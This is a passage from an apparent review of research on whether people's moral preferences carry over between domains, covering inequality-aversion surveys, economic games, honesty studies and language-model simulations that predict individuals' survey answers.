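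The estimates are also rough, because the sample had only 278 people. That is too few to reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 between attitudes to time and to inequality from zero, but enough to detect a correlation of 0.9, which would come close to justifying a single number for both attitudes.

Another limitation is that the question about the two families is partly factual. A person can believe that $1,000 makes almost as much difference to a rich family as to a poor one, and still think large differences in income are unfair. Kimball and colleagues say they wanted to know how averse to inequality people would be if they were utilitarians. Their survey does not show whether people who object to inequality as unfair also object more to leaving climate damage to future generations.

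The Spanish survey also suggests that people treat inequality differently from risk. Abásolo and Tsuchiya included questions in which there was a 50% chance that the whole community would suffer the loss and a 50% chance that no one would. When the loss was illness, about 56% of people were averse to this shared risk, compared with the 44% who were averse to having half the community fall ill. For income, 61% were averse to the shared risk and 62% to having half the community bear the loss.

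Someone who defends using a single η could reply that its value is an ethical choice for governments and doesn't have to match public opinion. On this view, people ought to treat the three questions alike, because in each an extra pound does less good to someone who has more. Survey evidence can't refute that. But economists who make this argument can't also infer η from how people behave towards risk, for instance when they buy insurance, and then present the resulting climate policy as what the public wants.

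There are also moral reasons to treat risk, inequality and climate damage differently. People who gamble may lose their own money, but when people accept inequality, somebody else usually bears the loss. Future generations will suffer from emissions they had no part in causing. A person could therefore be cautious with their savings, relaxed about high salaries and strict about climate damage without contradicting themselves.

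### How large the stakes are

A single η may not describe even one person's views about one good. The formula that uses η would give a value of about 24 for a Spanish respondent who found it equally bad for everyone to lose two weeks' income and for half the community to lose three weeks' income. An extra pound would then be worth about 19 million times as much to one person as to someone with twice the income, which is implausible.

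The number is so high because the losses are small compared with a year's income. A person who loses three weeks' income still has 94% of the year's income, so a strong preference for sharing the loss fits the formula only if η is extreme. The respondent probably just thinks it fairer for everyone to bear some of the loss. Abásolo and Tsuchiya acknowledge that a constant number may not fit people's preferences, and they use theirs only to compare answers within the survey.

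This affects predictions between domains. If researchers asked Ruth about small losses of income and large differences in lifespan, her two numbers could be far apart because the stakes differed in size. She would seem to care about equality in one domain but not the other, even if her attitude to both was the same.

### Unequal environments

Climate policy affects the environment as well as incomes, and people may have separate views about how equally society should share clean air or green spaces. Venmans and Groom asked 363 people to choose between projects that would improve air quality, forests or soil fertility in different places or at different times, and repeated the experiment with 183 others. They estimated an average η for each situation.

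| Inequality in environmental quality | Average η | How much more an improvement counts where quality is half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Between people at the same time | 2.9 | 7.5 times |
| Over time, with the environment getting worse | 2.0 | 4 times |
| Over time, with the environment getting better | 1.4 | 2.6 times |

The averages depended more on whether the inequality was between places or over time than on whether the question was about air, forests or soil. This suggests that a researcher could better predict how people would judge a fifty-year plan to clean up the air by asking about other long-term plans, perhaps for forests, than by asking how to share clean air between regions today.

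The difference between an η of 2.9 and one of 2.0 can have large effects on policy. If the environment gets worse by 1% a year and δ is again 1%, the Ramsey rule gives a negative discount rate, so improvements count for more the later they come. An improvement a century from now would count 2.7 times as much as the same improvement today if η is 2.0, and 6.7 times as much if η is 2.9.

These averages don't show whether the people most averse to inequality between places are also the most averse to inequality over time. Atkinson and colleagues found weak correlations for income, so the link may be weak for the environment too.

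## Economic games and observed behaviour

The surveys on equality asked people how a society should share its money, but in economic games people decide what to do with their own money. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum with a second player, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back.

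People can say on a questionnaire that fairness matters without giving up any money, but in an economic game they have to pay to be fair. Their choices in a game reflect both their moral views and how much they want the money, since someone can keep the whole £10 and still believe they should have shared it. The games all involve dividing money with strangers, so they are much more alike than moral questions about a kidney and a river. If people's choices in one game didn't predict their choices in another, we could hardly expect their preferences in one domain to predict those in a more distant one.

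### A model that fits the group but not the individuals

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 students play four games for real money. The students didn't learn what the others had done until the end. Eleven students gave answers that didn't fit a single clear preference, which left 61 for the analysis.

The researchers wanted to test a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike both having less than others and having more. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's satisfaction is

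x - α(y - x) when the other player gets more

x - β(x - y) when the other player gets less

Blanco and colleagues call α "envy" and β "guilt". They measured envy with the ultimatum game. A student who is equally happy to accept or reject an offer of £4.50 out of £20 has an α of about 0.41, because a loss of £0.41 for each pound of the £11 gap between the two shares cancels out the £4.50. They measured guilt with a version of the dictator game in which students chose between keeping £20 while a stranger got nothing and both getting the same smaller amount. A student who finds £7.50 each just as good as keeping the £20 has a β of about 0.63.

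These numbers lead to predictions about other decisions. In the ultimatum game, offering one more pound costs the proposer £1 but narrows the gap by £2. Anyone with a β above 0.5 should therefore keep raising the offer until the split is equal. The table shows what students actually offered, excluding two who offered more than half.

| | Guilt above 0.5 | Guilt below 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
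| Offered an equal split | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| Offered less | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 33 | 26 | 59 |

The model predicted the number of equal splits fairly well, but it did little better than chance at predicting which students would offer them. It predicted at least 33 equal splits, and 29 students offered one, a difference well within the range of chance. Only 18 of the 33 students predicted to offer an equal split did so. We would expect about 16 if guilt were unrelated to offers.

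The totals can match even when the predictions for individual students are wrong, because the group-level test compares only totals. If half of a group feels guilty and half shares equally, the model fits, even if guilt and sharing are unrelated. Public goods contributions followed the same pattern. The model predicted that 20 students would contribute nothing, and 17 students in total contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 predicted to give nothing contributed something.

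The opposite happened in another game, the prisoner's dilemma, where the model was badly wrong about the group but had some success in distinguishing between individuals. Players earn £14 each if both cooperate and £10 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns £17 and the other player earns £7. When the first player had already cooperated, the model predicted that 20 students would defect, and 38 did. But 80% of the students with low guilt defected, compared with 54% of the others.

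Blanco and colleagues also correlated the decisions without using the model. The table shows nine of the fifteen correlations. "Returning cooperation" means cooperating after the first player has cooperated.

| Pair of decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer and returning cooperation | 0.49 |
| Cooperating first and returning cooperation | 0.43 |
| Public goods contribution and returning cooperation | 0.41 |
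| Ultimatum offer and lowest offer accepted | 0.40 |
| Guilt in the dictator game and returning cooperation | 0.34 |
| Guilt in the dictator game and ultimatum offer | 0.13 |
| Guilt in the dictator game and public goods contribution | 0.13 |
| Lowest offer accepted and public goods contribution | 0.07 |
| Lowest offer accepted and guilt in the dictator game | -0.03 |

The fifteen correlations average about 0.21. With only 61 students, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, so some of the relationships it failed to find may be real but weak. The students were also more consistent than the model could explain. Blanco and colleagues compared four decisions, in which the cooperative choices were making an equal ultimatum offer, cooperating on each of the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma, and contributing at least half of the public goods money. Nine students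 made all four cooperative choices and eleven made none. If the decisions were unrelated, we would expect about eight such students in total, rather than twenty.

Blanco and colleagues think that different motives matter in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives often lacks another. Some decisions also depend on what people expect others to do. A student may offer half in the ultimatum game out of fairness, or for fear that the other player will reject anything less. People also tend to expect others to behave as they would themselves, which could explain why students who rejected low offers made higher offers themselves. Two choices can therefore correlate because both depend on the same belief about other people, even if neither reflects a moral view.

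### A general willingness to cooperate

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found more consistency in a larger group. In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), 576 people played the dictator, trust and public goods games, along with several games in which players could pay to punish others. Decisions to cooperate correlated at 0.41 on average, which gives a person a 63% chance of being on the same side of the median in two games. Decisions to punish correlated at 0.23, and there was almost no correlation between cooperating and punishing.

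Cooperation also correlated at 0.36 between occasions that were 124 days apart on average, slightly below 0.41. Most of what the games have in common therefore seems to last for months and not just reflect people's mood on the day. But cooperation correlated at only about 0.16 to 0.21 with single survey questions, which corresponds to a 55 to 57% chance.

The lack of a link between generosity and punishment matters for Ruth because reporting a colleague is a kind of punishment, and the person who does it may lose some friends. On this evidence, we could infer little from a person's generosity about whether they would be more lenient or more willing to defend the rules.

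Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern in data on more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, though most of the Norwegians played only the dictator game. Among the 605 who also played a public goods game, those who gave more in one game tended to give more in the other, with a correlation of 0.22. Giving in the dictator game hardly correlated with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma about four months later (0.05).

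In the same later survey, some Norwegians also played a version of the dictator game in which others could punish the stingiest player. Their giving in the two versions correlated at only 0.25, close to the 0.22 found between different games. Much of the inconsistency between games may therefore come from noise in single decisions, though the threat of punishment could also have changed people's behaviour.

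In the other three countries, people played the dictator and public goods games and answered a moral dilemma. Behaviour in the two games correlated at 0.31 in the United States, but only 0.12 in Sweden and 0.13 in Austria. Answers to the dilemma correlated at -0.08 with giving in the dictator game and not at all with contributions to the public good. This fits the earlier finding that views on sacrificing one person to save several have little to do with concern for strangers.

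Reigstad and colleagues also gave each person a stability score, which is 1 minus the difference between their average cooperation on two occasions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe stability as high because 71% of people scored above 0.67. But the score measures how close a person's two averages are, not whether people keep the same rank relative to each other. If the two averages were unrelated numbers picked at random from the whole scale, 56% of people would still score above 0.67, and the share would be higher if most of the numbers were near the middle. A comparison of types is more convincing. Norwegians who had given nothing in either of the first two games cooperated at a rate of about 30% four months later, compared with about 50% for those who had given part of their money.

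### A broad trait or just similar games?

People's choices in different games could correlate because some people are more cooperative in general. The choices could also correlate because all the games involve unearned money, an anonymous partner and no future contact. A person might respond consistently to that unusual situation but behave quite differently towards friends or colleagues.

*Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) tested these explanations on 276 people in Miami. Each person made six decisions in the dictator game and six in each role of the trust game. After the researchers removed random error, the three kinds of decision correlated at 0.47 to 0.56. They estimated a common factor, based mainly on how much people sent back in the trust game, and checked whether it predicted how participants described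 themselves. They also asked for descriptions of the participants from friends, relatives and partners, who had no reason to worry about how they themselves looked to the experimenters.

About 200 participants played again at least a week later. The table shows how strongly each session's common factor correlated with the descriptions.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, own description | 0.20 | 0.10 |
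| Altruism, others' description | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, own description | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, others' description | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, own description | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, others' description | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The first column suggests that the games measure something broader than behaviour in games. Friends found the more cooperative players more trustworthy, even though the friends hadn't seen them play. But the results in the second column are much weaker, and only the 0.24 is statistically significant. Players' decisions correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 between the sessions, so random play in the second session doesn't explain the weaker results.

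McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people first brought their everyday habits into the laboratory, such as sharing to keep a good reputation. By the second session, they had learned that nobody would find out if they were selfish, and on average they gave less. If so, the same game can measure a person's general cooperativeness the first time and their skill at reading the situation the next. The smaller sample may also have made some links harder to detect, but it doesn't easily explain why the correlation with self-reported trust fell from 0.21 to zero.

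Even in the first session, no single game predicted reported helping well. Giving in the dictator game, which many economists treat as a measure of altruism, correlated at only 0.04 with people's own reports of helping others and 0.03 with their friends' reports.

McAuliffe and colleagues also argue that critics expect too much. Haesevoets and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 among seven games and concluded that behaviour in one game explains less than 5% of the variance in another. That is correct for predicting behaviour in one game from behaviour in another. But if a hidden trait influences both games, and the games share nothing else, a correlation of 0.22 means that the trait accounts for 22% of the variance in each.

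### Strangers, teams and the climate

A few studies have compared people's behaviour in games with their views on larger questions. Climate change is an obvious choice because cutting emissions resembles a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from other people's sacrifices. Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, linked the decisions of 897 New Zealanders in four games to their answers in a national survey. Cooperation in the games correlated at 0.16 with belief in and concern about climate change, and at 0.10 with having made sacrifices to protect the environment. At these correlations, the chance that a person falls on the same side of the median on both measures is 55% for belief and concern, and 53% for sacrifices.

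Views on climate sacrifices and global poverty correlated more strongly in Kahane and colleagues' survey, at 0.23 or more. But people answered those questions together and in the same format, while the New Zealanders' games and survey had very little in common. The lower figures may therefore be a fairer estimate of how closely moral preferences in different domains are related, though the New Zealand survey measured sacrifices with a single question and the researchers didn't ask directly what people ought to do.

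Both links weakened when Claessens and colleagues controlled for party support. Green Party supporters cooperated more in the games than supporters of the two largest parties. As with the values in the American surveys, controlling for party may hide part of the effect if cooperative people are drawn to pro-environment parties.

Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, asked whether generous people also care about outsiders. They assigned 4,846 online workers to a yellow or a purple team and had them vote on which team would receive the larger payment. If neither team won by a large enough margin, nobody got anything. People who gave more in the dictator game felt slightly closer to the participants as a whole (equivalent to a correlation of 0.14). They were also slightly more willing to vote for the other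 team when it was ahead (0.05 early in the vote and 0.08 later). Knowing how much someone gave would make a guess about their vote only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate.

### Honesty and kindness in everyday life

The best-known study of moral conduct, published in 1928, is much older than these games. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at parties, in sports and at home. The children didn't know that anyone could detect what they did. Scores on different kinds of test correlated at only about 0.23 on average, so a child who cheated more than most in one setting had about a 57% chance of cheating more than most in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of separate habits tied to particular situations.

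Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's results in 1963 and found a common factor behind the tests, as did later researchers. He was right that some children were more honest than others overall, even though, as Hartshorne and May concluded, a child's behaviour on one test predicted little about their behaviour on the next. If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.23, one common factor accounts for about 36% of their total variance, compared with 17% if the tests were unrelated. An average of ten such tests would correlate at about 0.75 with an average of ten others.

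*A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view* (2015), by Meindl and colleagues, suggests that lingering doubts about moral traits may explain why researchers have paid so little attention to the role of personality in moral life. Bollich (2015) writes that modern psychologists have mostly studied moral thoughts and feelings, and seldom ordinary moral acts. To observe such acts, Bollich's team had people carry a recorder that captured snippets of sound over one or two weekends. Some people showed more sympathy or gratitude than others, and these differences were about as stable as differences in how often people used prepositions and articles.

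Consistency in a person's observed kindness from one weekend to the next is good evidence of stable differences in everyday kindness, because it doesn't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. But people tend to spend their weekends in the same places and with the same friends. Someone who often comforts friends at home may be no kinder than average to colleagues, so this stability doesn't establish consistency between domains.

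### From the laboratory to the street

In a 2015 working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested whether games predict how people treat others outside the laboratory. They had 363 people in London play seven games one day. On another day, as participants left the laboratory with £30 in cash, each met someone who made one of five requests: to help carry boxes, to lend a phone, or to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

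Of 48 correlations between behaviour in the games and responses to the requests, only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The games were slightly better at predicting how often people said they had helped others in the past, but no correlation was above 0.2. The published article, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), also concludes that the games explain behaviour in the field poorly.

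The experiment couldn't have detected weak links reliably, because only 44 to 73 people faced each request. People also varied little in whether they helped with the boxes, since 88% did. But small samples don't fully explain the result. If every true correlation had been 0.14, the average in the 2019 article's review of earlier studies, about eight of the 48 measured correlations would have been significant.

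By contrast, Benz and Meier found in *Do people behave in experiments as in the field?* (2008) that people who gave more in laboratory experiments also gave more to charity in real life. One reason for the difference may be that their experiments and the real decision were both about donations.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested this idea by changing the dictator game step by step until it resembled a real donation. Their participants, mostly students in Barcelona, played one or two of four versions. A few days later, they walked through a square where a woman was collecting for a medical, humanitarian or similar cause.

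 The table shows how well each version predicted what they gave her.

| Version of the game | Correlation with the real donation | Chance of being on the same side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game, sharing €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 57% |
| Sharing it with a charity | about 0.18 | 56% |
| Sharing it with a charity after earning it | about 0.58 | 70% |
| The same, but handing the money to a collector | 0.65 | 73% |

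Naming a charity made no clear difference on its own, but having people earn the money first made a big difference. Many people who gave nothing in the square had been generous with money the experimenters had just handed them, but they probably felt differently about money they had earned. Each version had only about 100 players, and different people played the later versions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

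The last version was almost the same act as the real donation, with a different charity and a few days in between. Its correlation of 0.65 nearly equals the retest reliability of answers to sacrificial dilemmas (0.66). So the result mostly shows that people behave consistently when they face nearly the same choice twice.

A few weeks later, the participants received an email about volunteering for charities. The more realistic versions of the game were no better than the standard one at predicting who would show interest. People who give money to a charity collector won't necessarily give their time to a charity.

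### Why some results look so much stronger than others

Two differences between the studies explain most of the disagreement: how similar the tasks were, and how many decisions the researchers combined.

| What the researchers compared | Decisions combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to one collector and giving to another | One on each side | 0.65 |
| Different games on the same day (Peysakhovich and colleagues) | One on each side | 0.41 |
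| Dictator and public goods games in Norway | One on each side | 0.22 |
| Different tests of children's honesty | One kind of test on each side | about 0.23 |
| Games and friends' descriptions, first session | Eighteen decisions, with random error removed | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Games and views on climate change | Five decisions, with random error removed | 0.16 |

Similarity between the decisions measured and the behaviour being predicted seems to matter more than the number of decisions. McAuliffe and colleagues combined eighteen decisions but got lower correlations with friends' descriptions than Wang and Navarro-Martinez got from a single donation. More rounds of the same games, like more questions about transplants, may do little to help predict a different kind of decision.

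Combining decisions helps more when the tasks differ. If single decisions in different games correlate at 0.22, as in Norway, the average of seven games would correlate at about 0.66 with the average of seven others. But it would correlate at only 0.38 with one new decision. Even with an unlimited number of games, that correlation couldn't exceed 0.47, which would give a 66% chance of correctly guessing whether a person falls above or below the median. What Ruth did the last time she caught someone padding a claim would probably be a better guide to whether she will report her colleague than how she shares money with strangers across many games.

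## AI models that predict one person's views across topics

Most of the studies so far reduced each person to one or two scores per domain. A language model can use everything a person has said, including their reasons, so it might find links that a single correlation would miss. If Ruth says she would ignore the waiting list because all that matters is how much good the kidney does, a model could use that reason to predict her view on the factory.

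Researchers test whether a model can predict a person's views by giving it some of that person's answers and asking it to predict the withheld ones. *Aplaud* (2026), which formulates this task for surveys, lists several companies that already sell model-generated answers as a substitute for human respondents.

### What a prediction has to beat

An accuracy of 70% means little until we know how hard the questions were. Three yardsticks help.

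Researchers can compare a model's accuracy across topics with three yardsticks. The first is the accuracy of predictions made without the person's answers. These can be the most common answer for everyone, the model's default answer, or a prediction from demographics such as age, income and sometimes political party. The second is the model's accuracy when it has the person's answers on the same topic, which shows whether it can use personal information at all. The third is how closely the person's own answers match when they are retested, which is again a realistic ceiling.

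Suppose a model predicts a person's answers correctly 60% of the time from demographics, 64% when it also sees their answers on another topic, and 76% when it instead sees their answers on the same topic. Answers on the other topic then add 4 percentage points, a quarter of the 16 that answers on the same topic add. If a study reported only the drop from 76% to 64%, we couldn't tell whether answers on the other topic had helped at all.

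### Healthcare, surveillance and zoning

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) applied all three yardsticks to the same people. They recruited over 120 people online to fill in questionnaires and be interviewed by a chatbot, which asked 8 to 20 questions and followed up on the reasons people gave. The topics were universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras and zoning (whether to allow bigger, taller apartment buildings in the person's neighbourhood). The researchers kept 54 participants after removing interviews that were too short, repetitive or thin.

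The models had two tasks. In one, they predicted a person's view of how one thing affects another, for example whether more reliable technology would increase or reduce support for cameras. In the other, they predicted how the person's views would change in a new situation, such as a rule that footage can be stored for only two days. The person rated their support from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale.

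The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| What the prediction used | Stance | Change of view |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
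| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Predictions of a person's stances were 16 points more accurate with an interview on the same topic than with demographics, but less than 0.1 points more accurate with an interview on another topic. For predicting changes of view, an interview on another topic raised accuracy by about 5 points, roughly a fifth of the 23-point gain from an interview on the same topic. This only brought GPT-4o from slightly below random guessing to slightly above it.

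The results for stances also varied between topics. The surveillance interview improved predictions about zoning by 12 points, but the healthcare interview made predictions about surveillance 8 points worse, and the zoning interview made predictions about healthcare 4 points worse. Each topic had only 108 to 126 stance questions, so much of this variation could be chance. When Li and colleagues accounted for the small number of participants, the plausible range for GPT-4o's accuracy with same-topic interviews was 69% to 80%. A study this small could easily miss a real improvement of a few points from an interview on another topic.

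Li and colleagues conclude that models match associations within a topic instead of following a person's way of reasoning. The results are consistent with that, but the same-topic test was also rather easy, because the stance questions came from the same conversation as the answers the model saw. In one zoning interview, the participant brought up crime in answer after answer, so their view on crime and housing was easy to predict. The two-week retest is also uncertain because it is based on only 13 people.

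Many of the questions are also partly factual. For example, two people who care equally about privacy can disagree about whether better cameras would threaten it. Predicting someone's beliefs about a policy's effects isn't quite the same as predicting what they think should be done.

The only other model that Li and colleagues tested across topics was Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. An interview on another topic raised its accuracy on stances from 50.9% to 55.8%, while an interview on the same topic raised it to 77.2%. They tested newer models only with same-topic interviews, so we don't know how well those models would predict across topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76.0% on stances and 68.6% on changes of view, and GPT-5.1 reached 73.4% and 67.1%. The newer models were somewhat better at predicting changes but hardly better at predicting stances.

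### Four people whose values seemed to carry over

In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue that predicting a person's views across topics should be possible because people express stable values whatever the subject. They report that in all five runs for each of four participants, GPT-4o predicted best from the person's views on the same topic, next best from their views on another topic, and worst from demographics alone.

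The order holds for a score that combines several measures, but not for accuracy. Two of the four had the same accuracy on stances with either interview, and for another, the interview on the other topic predicted changes of view no better than demographics did. Repeating the test five times also adds little evidence, since the model gives nearly the same answers each time.

More importantly, these four people weren't typical. An interview on another topic raised accuracy on their stances by an average of 31 points, compared with almost nothing for the whole group, so predictions for the other fifty people can't have improved on average. Some people's views may be easier to predict across topics, as Asendorpf's point about mixed populations would suggest, but testing this would require choosing those people before looking at the results.

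Li and colleagues also describe a participant who feared crime, opposed redistribution and distrusted government, and who therefore opposed both denser housing and universal healthcare but supported surveillance cameras. These themes are easy to see after reading all three interviews, but someone who had read only the healthcare interview might have expected the distrust of government to extend to police cameras. As in Schwartz's theory, the prediction depends on which value the person puts first.

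### Answers to the World Values Survey

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They turned 253 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers more than 70 countries, into statements such as "I believe in hell". For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 statements the person had endorsed and had it predict which of the possible answers the person gave to other questions.

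GPT-4o predicted a person's views correctly 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics and 63.5% with 200 statements. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have been right 65.0% of the time, more often than any of the ten untrained models tested. The participants were not retested, so these figures can't be compared with how consistently people repeat their own answers.

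In this main test, the statements and the predicted questions covered the same 13 categories. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that separates the domains by showing GPT-4o statements from only one category at a time. The table gives the results for four categories and the average for all 13.

| Category predicted | No information | One other category, on average | Most helpful other category | Same category |
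|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 42.3% | 65.2% | 75.9% |
| Ethical values | 65.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| Trust and membership | 53.9% | 54.9% | 59.9% | 73.4% |
| Security | 71.8% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| All thirteen | 54.8% | 53.6% | 61.2% | 62.9% |

On average, predictions based on a person's statements from another category were slightly less accurate than those based on no information, but some categories were related. Ethical values, which include whether suicide is ever justifiable, raised accuracy on religious values from 37.2% to 64.3%, and religious values raised accuracy on ethical values from 65.5% to 74.1%. Economic values didn't improve predictions about either.

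Some domains are linked closely enough for GPT-4o to predict one from the other, while other pairs seem to make its predictions worse. Part of the difference may come from how many statements the model was given, since the categories range from 3 statements about economic values to 42 about social ones. The "most helpful" column also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it picks the best of twelve results after the fact.

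### Simulations of a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

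*Identity from the Outside* (2026) recounts that the original result was 85% accuracy, compared with about 70% for predictions from demographics. Both figures are relative to how accurately people repeated their own answers two weeks later. That adjustment is reasonable, but it makes weak predictions look good. In the current version of the study, people repeated 79.5% of their answers, and predicting the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. Predicting the same answers for everyone would therefore score about 75% after the adjustment.

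The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o. Without the adjustment, it was right 60.4% of the time when given demographics, 69.4% with interviews, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both interviews and survey answers. Personal information therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographics result and the retest. This is a much better result than the ones above. Park and colleagues also found that the simulations matched the individual more often than they matched the model's generic answer.

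Park and colleagues withheld the answers to be predicted and removed questions that overlapped substantially with others, but the predicted questions weren't from a separate domain, so the model could still use the person's answers on related subjects. They estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. If someone says they are a full-time student, for instance, the model can infer that they probably have no boss.

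When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Much of the useful information must therefore either come up repeatedly or be so general that almost any part of the interview reveals it.

Predicting behaviour was harder than predicting attitudes. Participants also played five economic games for real money, including the dictator and public goods games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by an average of 0.27, and predictions from interviews and surveys combined were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. When participants chose a second time, their choices differed from their first by 0.21. Two hours of conversation and a long survey therefore did not help this model predict how someone would share money. This seems consistent with the weak correlations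 between games and survey answers in the earlier studies, although the simulations also tended to choose more selfishly than people do.

### Digital twins on new topics

A digital twin is a model that stands in for one particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building digital twins, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as four rounds of questions to 2,058 Americans about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and more. Twins given a person's answers predicted that person's answers on 17 held-out tasks with 71.7% accuracy, which was 87.7% of the accuracy with which people's first answers predicted their answers on a retest. But most of the tasks were well known and may have been in the model's training data, and the study did not compare the twins with predictions from demographics alone.

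Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the dataset to join 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, misinformation and luxury goods. To create each person's twin, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had it answer the new ones. Most of the new questions were therefore very different from those the person had already answered, though not all were moral questions.

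Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the gap is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 0.83.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation | Chance of being on the same side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 | 50% |
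| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 | 53% |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 | 55% |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 | 56% |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy once the model knew the person's demographics, which here included party and ideology, but they slightly improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. The model might predict 3 for both from their demographics, and 3 and 5 from their earlier answers. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The same distinction between levels and rank order applies to people's moral judgments.

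A correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the correlation between single decisions in different economic games. Correlations were somewhat higher for questions about helping others, and lower for political questions and questions where one answer would make a person look good. The last finding matters for moral questions because the AI twins tended to choose the respectable answer whatever the person had said.

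Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with a different setting. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where predictions often had a low average error just because they stayed close to what is typical.

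The contrast with the General Social Survey results may partly come from the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Peng and colleagues tested. But how closely the questions are related seems to matter at least as much. Other work also suggests that models rely heavily on similar questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that three recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, didn't always outperform simple methods that use only how close two questions are in meaning. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which withheld one question at a time in a test on attitudes to retirement, acknowledges that leaving closely related questions visible may have raised accuracy.

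### What a failed prediction can mean

When a model can't predict someone's view of zoning from their view of healthcare, the person may have given unreliable answers, the model may have missed a connection between the two views, or the views may be unrelated.

Unreliable answers can't explain Li and colleagues' main result. The model predicted the same answers whether it was given an interview on the same topic or on another one, so any noise in those answers would have made both sets of predictions less accurate.

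A more serious possibility is that the model was weak. Given a person's interview on another topic, GPT-4o predicted 58.6% of stances correctly, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 65.8% of the time. Because GPT-4o did worse than a method that requires no knowledge of the individual, its results are weak evidence about whether people's views are connected.

Jiang and colleagues also gave the same information to a different method. For each person, it found the 24 people in the World Values Survey with the most similar answers and predicted the majority view among them. Its predictions were right 73.7% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's when GPT-4o was given 200 of the person's statements. The answers clearly contained information that GPT-4o didn't use. But the method could use answers from the same category as the view it was predicting,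 and the most similar people may often have come from the same country, so the result doesn't show how much of that information helps predict views across domains.

The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made fuller use of the information it was given. It correctly predicted 69.3% of people's General Social Survey answers from their other survey answers. A statistical method got 72.6% right, but it also used each person's demographics and had learned from other participants how the answers correlate. If models this accurate still failed to predict across domains, it would be harder to attribute the failure to the model.

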